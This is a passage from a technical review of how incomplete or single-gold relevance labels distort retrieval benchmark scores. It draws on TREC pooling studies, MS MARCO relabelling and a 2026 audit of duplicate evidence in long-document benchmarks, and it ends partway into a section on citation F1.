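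The order of systems was more stable than the scores. With bpref-10, τ stayed above 0.9 until only half of the judgments remained on TREC-10, the noisiest collection, and only a quarter on TREC-8. Buckley and Voorhees give these thresholds only for bpref-10 and plot the other measures. In the plots, τ falls faster for mean average precision. For precision in the top ten, it drops early and then levels off, and on TREC-10 it is slightly higher than for bpref-10 once 40% or less of the judgments remain.

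Buckley and Voorhees also deleted documents from the collection while keeping the judgments, as happens when web pages disappear. The correlation with the original system rankings generally stayed above 0.9 until about half of the documents were gone. An evaluation with only one gold passage per question is more fragile, because once that passage is deleted, no answer can count as correct under the question's labels.

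The smallest judgment sets in the classical experiments are the closest to single-gold data. When only 1% of the judgments were kept, 78% of the topics in TREC-8 had exactly one relevant document left, as did 92% in TREC-10 and 90% in TREC-12. Buckley and Voorhees warn that results on the smallest sets probably reflect the tiny number of relevant documents more than incompleteness, because every measure becomes unstable with so few.

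Back-generated data differ from these sets in two ways. The deletion was random, so any relevant document could be the one that remained, whereas a back-generated question takes its wording from its gold passage. The experiment also kept at least ten judged negatives per topic, which back-generated sets lack.

If only one label per question survives, and each is equally likely to be the survivor, the hit rate averaged over many questions estimates average recall under the full labels. When *m* passages answer a question and a system returns *j* of them, the probability that it returns the one still labeled is *j*/*m*, which is also its recall on that question under the full labels.

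Randomly deleting all but one of the valid passages for each question can rank the wrong system first, even though the deletion doesn't favour any system. Suppose every question has four valid passages and the user needs only one. A system that finds exactly one of them on every question has a true hit rate of 100%, but it will score about 25% because the passage it finds has usually been deleted from the judgments. A system that finds all four on half of the questions and none on the rest has a true hit rate of 50% and will score about 50%. The second system ranks higher, although the first is much better for this user.

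Chance also affects scores more when there are few questions. For a system with an expected score of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and about 2 with 500. Some of the instability in the smallest TREC sets would disappear in a synthetic set with hundreds of questions. But adding questions does not correct for labels that consistently favour one kind of system.

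### Deleting what one team alone found

When a new system finds a relevant document that no contributing run returned, nobody has judged that document. The standard test of how much this matters treats each contributing run in turn as if it were new. The test comes from *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel's 1998 study of early TREC collections.

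1. Score a run with the official judgments.
2. Remove every relevant document that only this run put into the pool.
3. Score the run again and note the change.
4. Restore the judgments, repeat the steps for every other run in the pool, and average the changes.

Buckley and colleagues call this the *leave-out-uniques* test. They use a stricter version that removes everything that only one team contributed, because runs from the same team tend to overlap heavily. The table gives the results they report, using Zobel's original version for TREC-3 and TREC-5 and the stricter version for the others.

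| Collection | Average change in a run's score |
|---|---|
| TREC-5, main task | 0.5% |
| TREC-8, main task | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web pages | 1.1% |
| TREC-8, small web collection | 1.8% |
| TREC-3, main task | 2.2% |
| AQUAINT (2005), news | 3.2% |
| Terabyte track, 2005 | 3.9% |
| TREC-8, cross-language | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001, cross-language | 8.0% |
| Terabyte track, 2004 | 9.6% |

On the main TREC collections, the effect is too small to matter for most comparisons. The best run on TREC-8 had a mean average precision of 0.413, and 0.8% of that is about 0.003. Buckley and Voorhees calculate that two runs on TREC-8 must differ by 0.040 for 95% confidence that the higher-scoring run is really better.

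Despite these small changes, Zobel concluded that many relevant documents, possibly as many as half, had probably never been found, although the relative performance of systems appeared reliable. According to a NIST summary of his study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. This explains why the order of systems held, but it also means that the score on a single topic can be far off even when the average ranks systems correctly, which matters to a developer who reads individual failures.

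TREC's main task also had advantages that a synthetic evaluation set lacks. Many teams took part, and some submitted manual runs, in which a person writes or revises the queries. *Overview of the Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)*, by Voorhees and Harman, reports that documents returned only by manual runs made up 21% of the pool and 24% of the relevant documents, while those returned only by automatic runs made up 56% of the pool but 9% of the relevant documents. NIST also chose narrower topics over the years to make the judgments more complete, and the average number of relevant documents per topic fell from 277 at the first TREC to 93 at the seventh.

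The cross-language tasks had fewer participants. In 2001, ten teams searched a collection of Arabic documents. According to NIST's *Overview* of that track, on average 40% of the relevant documents a team found were ones no other team had found. A team that searched the collection later and found a similar share of new relevant documents would have received no credit for them.

### The AQUAINT collection

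On AQUAINT, a collection of about 1.03 million news stories, scores changed by an average of 3.2%, but one run lost nearly a quarter of its score. For TREC 2005, NIST reused 50 topics on which earlier systems had done badly and which assessors had already judged on an older collection about half the size. Fifty runs contributed their top 55 documents per topic, compared with the usual 100. According to Buckley and colleagues, NIST still expected a good pool because the runs were unusually varied. Some involved people, and several used the older judgments.

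One of the fifty, called *sab05ror1*, came from Buckley's company, Sabir Research. Sabir's system built each query from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the topic's relevant documents from the older collection, whereas most systems use the words of the topic. It then adjusted the terms' weights until the query separated relevant from irrelevant documents in that collection. These queries reached a mean average precision of 0.90 on the older collection but only 0.266 on AQUAINT, slightly above the median.

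The run nevertheless contributed 2,750 documents, of which about 405 were relevant and had not been put into the pool by any of the other 49 runs. No run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher ratio. Earlier runs with many unique relevant documents were usually manual and tended to be among the best. When Buckley and colleagues removed the unique documents, the score of sab05ror1 fell from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest fall was 12%, for a manual run from the University of Maryland that had the highest score, and no other run lost more than 8%.

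To find out why, the researchers compared the relevant documents in the two collections. For each topic, they calculated the share of these documents containing each word of the topic's title, then averaged the shares, adjusting for rare words. A value of 1 means every document contains every title word.

| Documents | Average share containing a title word |
|---|---|
| Judged relevant, older collection | 0.588 |
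| Judged relevant, AQUAINT | 0.719 |
| Found relevant only through sab05ror1 | 0.530 |
| Everything sab05ror1 returned | 0.388 |
| Everything the other runs returned | 0.600 |

AQUAINT had the higher value on 48 of the 50 topics. Buckley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pool relative to the collection. A good search system ranks documents containing the topic's words near the top, and a collection with twice as many documents has roughly twice as many of these. In the older collection, they had become less common by rank 55. In AQUAINT, they still filled the rankings at that depth, and the chance that the next document was relevant was still high. The pool therefore ended before it reached many relevant documents that used other words. The effect was no stronger on topics with many relevant documents than on topics with few.

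The collections also differ in other ways, such as the sources of the documents and the people who judged them. Buckley and colleagues think these differences probably didn't change how often title words occur, and the 405 documents are direct evidence that relevant documents with fewer title words existed. As a check, they built a similar run for the TREC-8 small web collection and judged its first 15 unjudged documents per topic. They found less than one new relevant document per topic, so searching with terms from older relevant documents doesn't always expose a large gap.

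Like back-generated questions that copy their source's wording, the bias on AQUAINT gives keyword search an advantage.

Buckley and colleagues argue that comparisons among the 50 contributing runs remain fair. A new system, however, can lose credit for relevant documents that were never judged. Their example is a system that searches by concepts and returns many relevant documents without title words. If a new system beats the published results anyway, the improvement is probably real, but if it does worse, the result is ambiguous.

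Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, consider pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. They use the existing judgments to predict the missing ones automatically, which produces a less biased set. This gave more accurate evaluations than methods such as bpref, especially when the judgments were plentiful but strongly biased against some systems. A back-generated set may be just as biased, but it has only one judgment per question, which gives a program very little to base its predictions on.

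### Pools built from one kind of system

In most older collections, the judged documents came from keyword systems, while most new systems are neural. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated this situation with the TREC 2019 runs for 43 queries, including those behind DL19, the passage collection on which Rank1 had done so badly. The two tasks, document search and passage search, each had 26 or 27 runs from neural systems and 11 from traditional systems such as BM25.

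They drew about half of the traditional runs at random, kept only the judgments that pooling their top ten results would have produced, and scored the runs outside the pool. If they drew one run from a team, they put all of that team's runs of the same type into the pool, so that no near-copy of a pooled run remained among the runs being tested. They repeated this ten times and then did the same with neural runs. The table shows the average τ between the resulting rankings and those from the full judgments.

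| Task and source of the pool | nDCG at 10, neural systems | nDCG at 10, all systems | MRR, neural systems | MRR, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, traditional | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Documents, neural | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Passages, traditional | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Passages, neural | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

With a traditional pool, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was not useful for determining which neural system was better. If a neural system's first relevant result is unjudged, MRR is calculated from the next one labelled relevant, which may be much further down. Neural runs also found more relevant documents near the top than traditional runs did, so the traditional pools were missing the documents that matter most to the score. Single-gold evaluations may have the same problem, since they often use MRR with even fewer labels.

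The neural pools drew on more than twice as many runs, which probably explains part of the difference. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more varied traditional pools might do better. But the same traditional pools ranked the remaining traditional systems fairly well by nDCG, with a τ of 0.77 for documents and 0.79 for passages, so a shortage of runs can't easily explain why they did worse on neural systems. The neural pools were at least as good as the traditional ones even for ranking traditional systems.

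Yilmaz and colleagues left open whether a pool that includes neural runs is fair to newer neural systems. Later tests of Rank1 on DL19, whose full pool included neural runs, suggest that it may not be.

### Ranking systems when none of them contributed

The leave-out-uniques test removes one team at a time and keeps every other team's labels, which makes a high τ easy to get. Suppose a collection has 30 runs, three of them from the omitted team. Only 84 of the 435 pairs of runs involve that team. Even if half of those 84 pairs end up in the wrong order, τ is still 0.81 as long as the other pairs keep their order.

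In *Corpus Subsampling*, Fröbe, Parry and colleagues also tested a harder case. They took the runs from nine TREC tasks, left out the weakest quarter, and calculated the score each remaining run would get if its own team had not contributed to the judgments. They compared these runs only with one another, so missing labels affected every score in the ranking. They used a version of τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

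| Collection | Number of documents | Average change in nDCG at 10 | τ, one team omitted | τ, all scores from omitted teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 0.5 million | −0.007 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | −0.005 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| ClueWeb09 (web pages) | 1.0 billion | −0.041 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| ClueWeb12 (web pages) | 0.7 billion | −0.072 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The last column is the better guide to back-generated evaluation sets, where none of the systems under test helped to choose the labels. On ClueWeb12, omitting one team looks almost harmless, but the ranking of omitted teams correlates only weakly with the true ranking. Fröbe and colleagues associate low values with large collections and few pooled runs. One ClueWeb12 task had only 30 runs, compared with 110 for Robust04.

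Condensed lists, which drop unjudged documents before scoring, did not reliably solve the problem. They raised τ between omitted teams from 0.30 to 0.70 on ClueWeb12 but hardly changed it on the other three collections. When only one team was missing, they lowered τ on ClueWeb09 from 0.93 to 0.83.

Removing most unjudged documents from the collection causes an error in the opposite direction. LOFT, a benchmark for language models that can read very long inputs, builds small collections from relevant documents and randomly chosen others. When Fröbe and colleagues simulated this method with 1,000 documents, nDCG rose by 0.31 to 0.53 on the three web collections because the smaller collections lacked most of the misleading documents that systems would normally return. Shrinking a collection this way avoids many false misses but makes the search much too easy.

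### Relevant documents that no system found

Deletion experiments treat the full set of judgments as the truth and compare part of it with the whole, so they can't measure the effect of valid documents that no system in the pool returned. If Sabir Research had not taken part in 2005, for example, nobody would have judged its 405 documents in AQUAINT. The test on the other 49 runs would probably have shown one large change, for a manual run with the best score in the pool. That pattern is familiar at TREC, so it might not have raised suspicion.

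When all systems overlook the same documents, removing any one system changes little, so the leave-out-uniques test can miss the bias. The terabyte collections, with 25 million web pages each, may be a real case of this. The 2005 version had an average change of only 3.9% in the test, and average precision and bpref ranked its runs almost identically. But each team had to submit a search using only the title words, and most runs were of this kind. On average, a title word appeared in about nine in ten of the documents judged relevant. Buckley and colleagues believe the judgments are biased, although their evidence is circumstantial because no run like sab05ror1 took part.

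Finding more relevant documents doesn't necessarily make the judgments fairer. Voorhees describes a method that saves effort by judging more documents from runs that have already produced relevant ones. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100, and a third of the relevant documents the method collected came from that run. She adds that nobody knows how to build a set of judgments guaranteed to be unbiased, or how to prove that an existing set is unbiased.

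A developer can run a deletion experiment on a back-generated set only if it records several valid passages per question, because deleting a question's only label leaves nothing to score against. The developer keeps one label for each question, scores the systems again and counts how often a system returned a known valid passage but not the one still labeled. That count is a lower bound on the false misses under the remaining labels, because it excludes valid passages that were never labeled in the original set.

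## Studies in which people judged what had been left out

To count the relevant documents that were never judged, people have to read results the original assessors never saw. Researchers have done this for TREC-8, a collection with deep pools, and for MS MARCO, where most queries have a single labelled passage. The new judgments hardly changed the ranking of systems on TREC-8, but they changed the order of the top systems on MS MARCO.

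### TREC-8 after two decades

NIST built the TREC-8 collection in 1999 from about 525,000 news articles and government documents. For each of 50 topics, assessors judged the top 100 documents from 71 runs, which came to about 1,740 documents per topic. None of these runs used modern neural models, so some researchers doubted that the collection could evaluate such models fairly.

For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) produced five new runs, two with keyword search and three with neural models. They pooled the top 50 documents of these runs with those of 52 submissions from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pool. After they removed the documents that already had judgments, 3,842 remained, which NIST assessors judged without knowing which system had returned them. The 1999 assessors were unavailable, so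 the new ones first read the old judgments to learn how their predecessors had interpreted each topic.

The assessors found 158 relevant documents, 4% of those they read, and none on 18 topics. The collection already had 4,728 known relevant documents, so the total grew by about 3%. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, fewer than one for every two topics.

The researchers then scored 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded set. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision in the top ten. A τ of 0.993 means that only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. Only 655 pairs include a new run, but even if all 30 changes were among them, about 95% of those 655 pairs would have kept their order. The new runs' own ranks confirm that the high τ does not hide a problem with them.

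| New run | Mean average precision, 1999 judgments | Rank | Mean average precision, expanded judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.252 | 76 | 0.250 | 74 |
| BM25, with words from the first results added to the query | 0.275 | 50 | 0.272 | 50 |
| monoBERT (neural reranker) | 0.273 | 52 | 0.272 | 51 |
| TCT-ColBERT (dense retrieval) | 0.221 | 96 | 0.220 | 96 |
| uniCOIL (neural weighting of words) | 0.234 | 85 | 0.233 | 84 |

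Scores on single topics were less stable. Topic 432 had 28 known relevant documents and gained four. On that topic monoBERT moved up 53 places, although its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that the neural models are the weak point of the study. They trained the models on MS MARCO and did not adapt them to TREC-8. Two of the three did worse than plain BM25, so they were not very likely to find many overlooked documents. Weller and colleagues add that the largest model in the test was BERT, which is small by current standards.

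Voorhees and colleagues also can't rule out what they call a "magical" run, which TREC-8 would score unfairly. It would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many topics. They consider this unlikely, partly because NIST chose topics it expected to have few relevant documents. One run can find hundreds of relevant documents that no other run finds, as the Sabir run did on AQUAINT, but AQUAINT was twice as large as TREC-8 and its pool was shallower.

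Many researchers credit the quality of TREC-8 to its manual runs, in which people helped with the searching. Voorhees and colleagues therefore removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, and checked whether the neural runs and the unpooled automatic runs from 1999 would have found them. These runs recovered fewer than 100. Even with about a fifth of the known relevant documents missing, the ranking of systems by mean average precision barely changed (τ = 0.982). The automatic runs had not returned the missing documents in their top 100, so the removal had little effect on their scores, and the manual runs had been far enough ahead to stay ahead.

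### MS MARCO and its single labels

MS MARCO's labels took much less work per query. The queries come from Bing's search logs. For each one, Bing retrieved documents, a program extracted ten candidate passages, and an assessor marked a passage that contained an answer. Assessors were not asked to mark every such passage or, apparently, to choose the best one.

*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* had crowd workers compare two passages for each of the 6,980 development queries and choose the one that "best answers the question". One was the labelled passage, and the other came from a neural ranker that was more than a year old and had dropped to 30th place on the leaderboard. For 5,112 queries, the ranker's top result differed from the labelled passage, and workers compared the two. For the other 1,868, the top result was the labelled passage, so workers compared it with the ranker's second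 result as a control.

| Comparison | Workers preferred the labelled passage | Workers preferred the other passage |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled passage and a different top result | 2,116 (41%) | 2,996 (59%) |
| Labelled passage in first place and the second result | 1,228 (66%) | 640 (34%) |

If the labelled passage was the better one in every control pair, the workers chose wrongly about a third of the time. Random errors pull any result towards 50%, so the true preference for the ranker's results is probably stronger than 59%. With an error rate of 34% in both directions, it would be 77%. But the second result must be the better passage in some control pairs, so the error rate is probably lower than 34% and the true preference between 59% and 77%.

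The researchers then tested how better labels would change the leaderboard. For 500 queries, they pooled the labelled passage with the top passage from each of the leading runs they could obtain, and workers compared each pair of passages once. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. The table shows mean reciprocal rank on these queries for the ten highest-placed of the 16 runs in the study.

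| Run | Original labels | Rank | New labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.401 | 1 | 0.507 | 7 |
| B | 0.395 | 2 | 0.564 | 3 |
| C | 0.388 | 3 | 0.583 | 1 |
| D | 0.386 | 4 | 0.504 | 8 |
| E | 0.372 | 5 | 0.496 | 10 |
| F | 0.370 | 6 | 0.570 | 2 |
| G | 0.366 | 7 | 0.520 | 6 |
| H | 0.361 | 8 | 0.562 | 4 |
| I | 0.354 | 9 | 0.546 | 5 |
| J | 0.344 | 10 | 0.499 | 9 |
| Imaginary system that always puts the original label first | 1 | | 0.332 | |

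Over all 16 runs, τ between the two rankings is 0.65. The weak runs raise that figure because they stay near the bottom with either set of labels. Among the ten runs in the table, 19 of the 45 pairs change order, which gives a τ of only 0.16. Some of the swapped pairs have scores so close that chance could explain the change. Even so, the imaginary system with a perfect score on the original labels ranks below all ten real ones under the other set.

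A follow-up, *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Craswell and colleagues, 2022), collected 10,697 comparisons for 50 queries and 63 runs from TREC 2021. The ranking of runs based on all the comparisons had a τ above 0.8 with a ranking based only on each query's best passage, and a τ below 0.5 with the ranking from the MS MARCO labels. The first figure is somewhat circular, since the best passages come from the same comparisons. But the run that came first on the MS MARCO labels was just below the median on preferences.

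They also ran a simulation close to single-gold scoring. For each query they picked one passage at random from those that TREC's assessors had graded highest and treated it as the only right answer. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared each ranking of systems with the official nDCG ranking. In 95% of the trials τ was between 0.485 and 0.735. So even when the one label is an excellent passage and its selection favours no system, the ranking from 50 queries can differ a lot from the ranking with full labels.

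The real MS MARCO labels had a τ of 0.513, near the bottom of that range. They also produced much higher scores. The best run's mean reciprocal rank was 0.37 with the real labels, but between 0.12 and 0.22 with the random ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that rankers tuned heavily on MS MARCO now rank the kind of passage that MS MARCO labels higher than other passages. If so, the labels are biased as well as sparse.

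The leaderboard's organisers defended it in *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021). They resampled the queries 1,000 times, and the top run on the document leaderboard stayed first in 91% of the trials and never dropped below third, so its place was not due to a lucky set of queries. However, resampling reuses the same labels and can't reveal a bias in them. A better test used 45 held-out queries that also had full TREC judgments. On these queries, the top run's expected rank was fourth by reciprocal rank and third by nDCG with the sparse labels, and fifth and sixth with the full judgments. The change of queries therefore accounts for part of the drop from first place.

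*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) also reports general agreement between the two kinds of label and calls the leaderboard results "at least somewhat indicative" of those from pooled judging. This fits the pattern in the preference study. Single labels seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but unreliable for choosing among the strong ones.

### Objections to preference judgments

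People can prefer one passage even when both are relevant, so the 59% is not a false-miss rate. For a query about waltz steps in the MS MARCO study, the labelled passage gives the leader's steps and refers to a diagram that the reader can't see, while the preferred passage explains the basic box step. Both could count as relevant. Still, a passage that people prefer to an accepted answer is probably acceptable too, so the 2,996 wins suggest many false misses. The RocketQA developers examined their dense retrieval system's top-ranked unlabelled passages and judged 70% of them relevant.

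Comparing documents in pairs can also be expensive. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, while ordinary judging needs only one decision per document. Comparing every pair in the MS MARCO pools for all 6,980 queries would have taken 141,887 comparisons and cost over $34,000. The researchers reply that an evaluator who wants only the best answer can compare each new top result with the current best one.

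This shortcut works well only if preferences are consistent, so that a passage that beats the current best would also beat the passages the current best has beaten. But on 46 of the 500 MS MARCO queries, crowd workers' preferences among three passages formed a circle. When Yan and colleagues ran their final round of comparisons twice, the two rounds shared a best passage on only 22 of 50 topics. They recommend merging both rounds, which leaves fewer ties. Such errors make the labels noisy, but there is no obvious reason why they would favour one system.

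The new labels could favour some systems, because the candidates came from the leading runs' top results. The MS MARCO researchers checked one run that had gained from the new labels. They removed the passages it had contributed, and it still did better than before against similar runs.

Yan and colleagues argue that labelling the best passage also makes an evaluation easier to reuse, because an unjudged result then causes an error only if it is better than the best known passage, which is rarer than being relevant. This argument doesn't hold for duplicates. Of the 1,570 passages in their pools, 460 had an exact duplicate in the same pool. A system that returns a duplicate of the labelled passage gets no credit unless someone has merged the two.

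### Why the results differ

The two collections differ in how many documents people read, how many systems supplied them and how many labels each question has.

| Collection | Source of the candidates | Documents judged per question | Known relevant documents per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | Top 100 from 71 varied runs | About 1,740 | About 95 |
| DL19 (passages) | Top 10 from each run, plus documents chosen by a classifier | About 215 | Many |
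| MS MARCO, development set | Ten passages from one search engine | About 10 | 1 for 94% of queries |
| Typical back-generated set | The passage given to the question writer | At most 1 | 1 |

Three more relevant documents hardly change a score when 95 are already known for each topic, but when a question has only one label, a single unlabelled passage can decide whether the system gets any credit. The variety of the runs matters too, because a document that one kind of system misses may still reach the pool through another. Voorhees and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their result differs from that of Yilmaz and colleagues, who found that pools from traditional systems ranked neural ones badly. Yilmaz and colleagues deliberately studied shallow pools, which are bound to give noisier results.

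DL19, the TREC collection from 2019, falls between the two extremes. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) concluded that its judgments were complete enough to evaluate new rankers without extra judging. The later relabelling for Rank1, which covered 295 labels, casts doubt on this. Of the unjudged passages in MonoT5's top ten results, 19 of 38 were relevant, and for the largest Rank1 model, 69 of 78 were. On TREC-8 the share was only 4%. The TREC-8 assessors read down to rank 50, where relevant documents are scarcer, and the models were weaker, so the results from the two collections aren't directly comparable. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a pool can be adequate for one generation of systems but not for the next.

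A pool can also fail when there are too many relevant passages to find. For 2021, the organisers of the TREC deep learning track made the passage collection nearly 16 times larger. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), the number of relevant results raised serious doubts about whether the 2021 test collection was reusable. For 2022, the organisers chose queries whose Bing results they had not added to the collection, partly to reduce the number of relevant passages per query.

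A back-generated set resembles MS MARCO much more than TREC-8. It is worse in one respect, because an MS MARCO assessor saw ten candidates, whereas the model that writes a question is usually given only the source text. But the effect may not be the same size as in MS MARCO. MS MARCO queries are ordinary web searches, such as whether skin cancer is genetic, and many web pages answer them. A question about a detail in one support ticket may be answered nowhere else in the collection. Developers should therefore expect the same kind of error but measure its size on their own documents.

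### Human checks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent benchmarks with careful labelling have few gaps. *MRMR* (2025) tests searches over text and images in specialist fields. Its annotators looked for related queries and labelled documents across them. People then audited the best model's top results and found that 2.5% of 120 documents in one group of tasks, and 3.3% in another, were relevant but labelled irrelevant. *ProSearch* (2026) tests searches for laboratory protocols. When the top ten results from 19 systems on 300 queries were checked, 1.86% of the newly judged candidates were relevant.

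These are rates per document, and the rate per question can be much higher. If each of ten results had a 2.5% chance of being an unlabelled right answer, up to a quarter of the questions could have one. The per-document rates are still far below those on DL19, and they show that a benchmark's builders can leave few relevant documents unlabelled by looking for others in advance.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested whether new assessors' judgments would change the ranking of systems. Eight retrieval researchers judged DL19 passages again, two per topic. They often disagreed with the original assessors, yet τ between the rankings of systems was still 0.88 to 0.90. Rankers based on large language models changed position the most. All of the passages already had a judgment, so the study can't reveal missing labels,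 but it suggests that disagreement between assessors has little effect on the ranking when each topic has many labels. In a set with one label per question, no other label for that question can offset a doubtful one.

Most of the other recent human judgments were made to check language models' labels. *ARHN* (2026) had two assessors read 500 hard negatives to test whether models could recognise the relevant ones. Agreement between the models and the assessors was only modest, with a κ of 0.31 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had seven annotators judge 700 passages to test automatic labelling methods, and they found 212 relevant.

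Kochergin and Konovalov come closest to repeating the MS MARCO study on recent data, but with models as the judges. They looked at questions for which a search had returned no gold document in its top five results. The results still contained the answer in 28% of these cases with the weakest of their four search systems, and in 72% with the strongest. Both percentages depend on how well a language model can recognise an answer.

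## Audits of benchmarks that record one location per fact

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. An annual report may give the year's profit in several financial statements, and a survey report may give a result in a chart, in the text and in the summary. A benchmark that records only one of these places as evidence treats the others as wrong. In an October 2026 audit, Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in two benchmarks of questions about long documents, and how much it changes the scores.

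One example comes from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark in which people marked the evidence pages by hand. A question asks for the highest recorded percentage of voters who thought that a campaign involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The answer is 92%, and the gold evidence is a chart on page 7. The same number also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A search system that returns page 34 gets no credit, and a model that cites page 34 is scored as citing the wrong source. If a tester covers the chart on page 7 to find out whether the model's answer depends on it, the model can still read the number elsewhere.

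### Fact units and equivalent evidence sets

To decide which places count as evidence, Yuan and colleagues split each reference answer into *fact units*, the single facts needed to derive it. A simple lookup has one fact unit, while a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. The audit leaves out questions about a whole document, such as how many line plots it contains, because their evidence has no particular location.

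An *instance* of a fact unit is any region of the document that establishes the fact by itself, such as a paragraph, a group of table cells or a chart. Instances outside the gold evidence are *copies*. A *strict copy* states the same value for the same thing, such as "fully 92%" for "92%". A *loose copy* supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for "33%". Two regions that establish a fact only when read together are not copies, and neither is a pointer such as "see page 16".

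The *equivalent evidence set* of a fact unit *u* contains its gold instances and its strict copies:

*E*(*u*) = {gold instances of *u*} ∪ {strict copies of *u*}

For the 92% question, the set contains four pages. A search now succeeds at *k* if the first *k* results include at least one page from each fact unit's set. A search for a ratio still has to find both numbers, but each can come from any page in its set.

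### How many questions have a copy

Claude, a language model, made all the annotations following a written protocol. It searched each document for the relevant words and numbers, read the surrounding text and looked at images of the pages when necessary. The MMLongBench-Doc sample consisted of 60 questions used to settle the protocol and 160 for the main estimate. Claude also annotated 200 questions from the second benchmark, MMDocRAG, in which a model receives 15 candidate passages and images for each question and must cite the ones that support its answer.

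| Share of questions with a copy outside the gold | MMLongBench-Doc | MMDocRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Strict copies | 19.5% | 28.1% |
| Strict or loose copies | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Strict copies, corrected after human review | 30% to 33% | 34% to 36% |

Two people independently annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found strict copies for half of these questions and none for the other half. The reviewers agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.93). They confirmed all 15 of Claude's positive cases on MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 on MMDocRAG, where the other two were loose copies. On each benchmark, both reviewers also found copies for 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. One of these copies was a label on a bar in a figure, which a text search can't find.

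The corrected rate combines these results. If *r* is Claude's rate, *c* the share of its positive cases that the reviewers confirmed, and *m* the share of its negative cases in which they found a copy, then

corrected rate = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*m*

For MMLongBench-Doc, the corrected rate is 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 2/15, or about 30%. Counting copies that only one reviewer found raises it to 33%. The correction is imprecise because *m* is estimated from only 15 questions. The 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from 4% to 38%, which corresponds to corrected rates from 22% to 50%.

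The 60 questions used to settle the protocol had a rate of 43%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 19.5%. Yuan and colleagues can't rule out that they labelled more generously early on, so they use the lower figure as their estimate.

Careless annotation probably didn't cause the missing copies. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) reports that the builders of MMLongBench-Doc filtered the documents and had annotators reconsider their work with model feedback and check each other's questions. A question can pass all of these checks even if the annotators recorded one correct page and left out another.

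In the combined MMLongBench-Doc samples, the share of questions with a strict copy varied widely by document type: 54% for financial reports (14 of 26), 28% for research reports, 26% for academic papers and 4% for tutorial slides. In about half of the affected test questions, a copy had a different form from the gold evidence, typically a sentence that repeated a value from a chart.

### What copies do to retrieval scores

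The audit scored four search systems on 208 MMLongBench-Doc questions. BM25 and E5, a dense retriever, search the text, while ColPali and ColQwen2 search page images. The table shows how often the first result was correct on the 46 questions with a strict copy on a different page, and how much the score rose over all 208 questions when copies counted as correct.

| System | Gold pages only | Any page in the equivalent set | Rise in points | Rise over all 208 questions |
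|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 43.5% | 24 | 5 |
| E5 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 20 | 4 |
| ColPali | 37.0% | 54.3% | 17 | 4 |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 56.5% | 13 | 3 |

The overall effect is small because 162 of the 208 questions have no copy of the answer on another page. For BM25, a 24-point effect on the other 46 questions becomes about 5 points across all 208. The effect would probably be larger for a collection made up mostly of financial reports.

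The weaker systems lost more to false misses, whereas on DL19 the reranker Rank1 lost more than the older systems it turned out to beat. Yuan and colleagues point out that the image-based systems find the gold page itself more often, so they depend less on copies. The choice of gold evidence may also contribute, because a text search is more likely to find the copy when the recorded evidence is a chart and the copy is a sentence. The image-based systems stayed ahead when copies were credited, but ColQwen2's lead over BM25 on the 46 questions fell from 24 points to 13.

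A common shortcut is to accept any page that contains the words of the answer, as Karpukhin and colleagues did for Wikipedia passages. This works badly on these documents because, for 46% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear as text on any page that supports it. ColQwen2 scored lower under this rule (39.1%) than with the gold pages alone (43.5%).

On the full set of questions, faults in the recorded gold labels lowered scores more than missing copies did. Replacing the benchmark's page labels with verified ones raised the four scores by 5 to 10 points, even before copies were counted as correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to labelling errors. But they found wrong pages for only 12 questions, and ColQwen2 gained about 21 correct results, so part of the rise must have another cause. One possibility is that scoring with the original labels requires every recorded page, including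 pages that aren't needed for the answer.

### Why a citation score can reward repetition

MMDocRAG scores a model's citations with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

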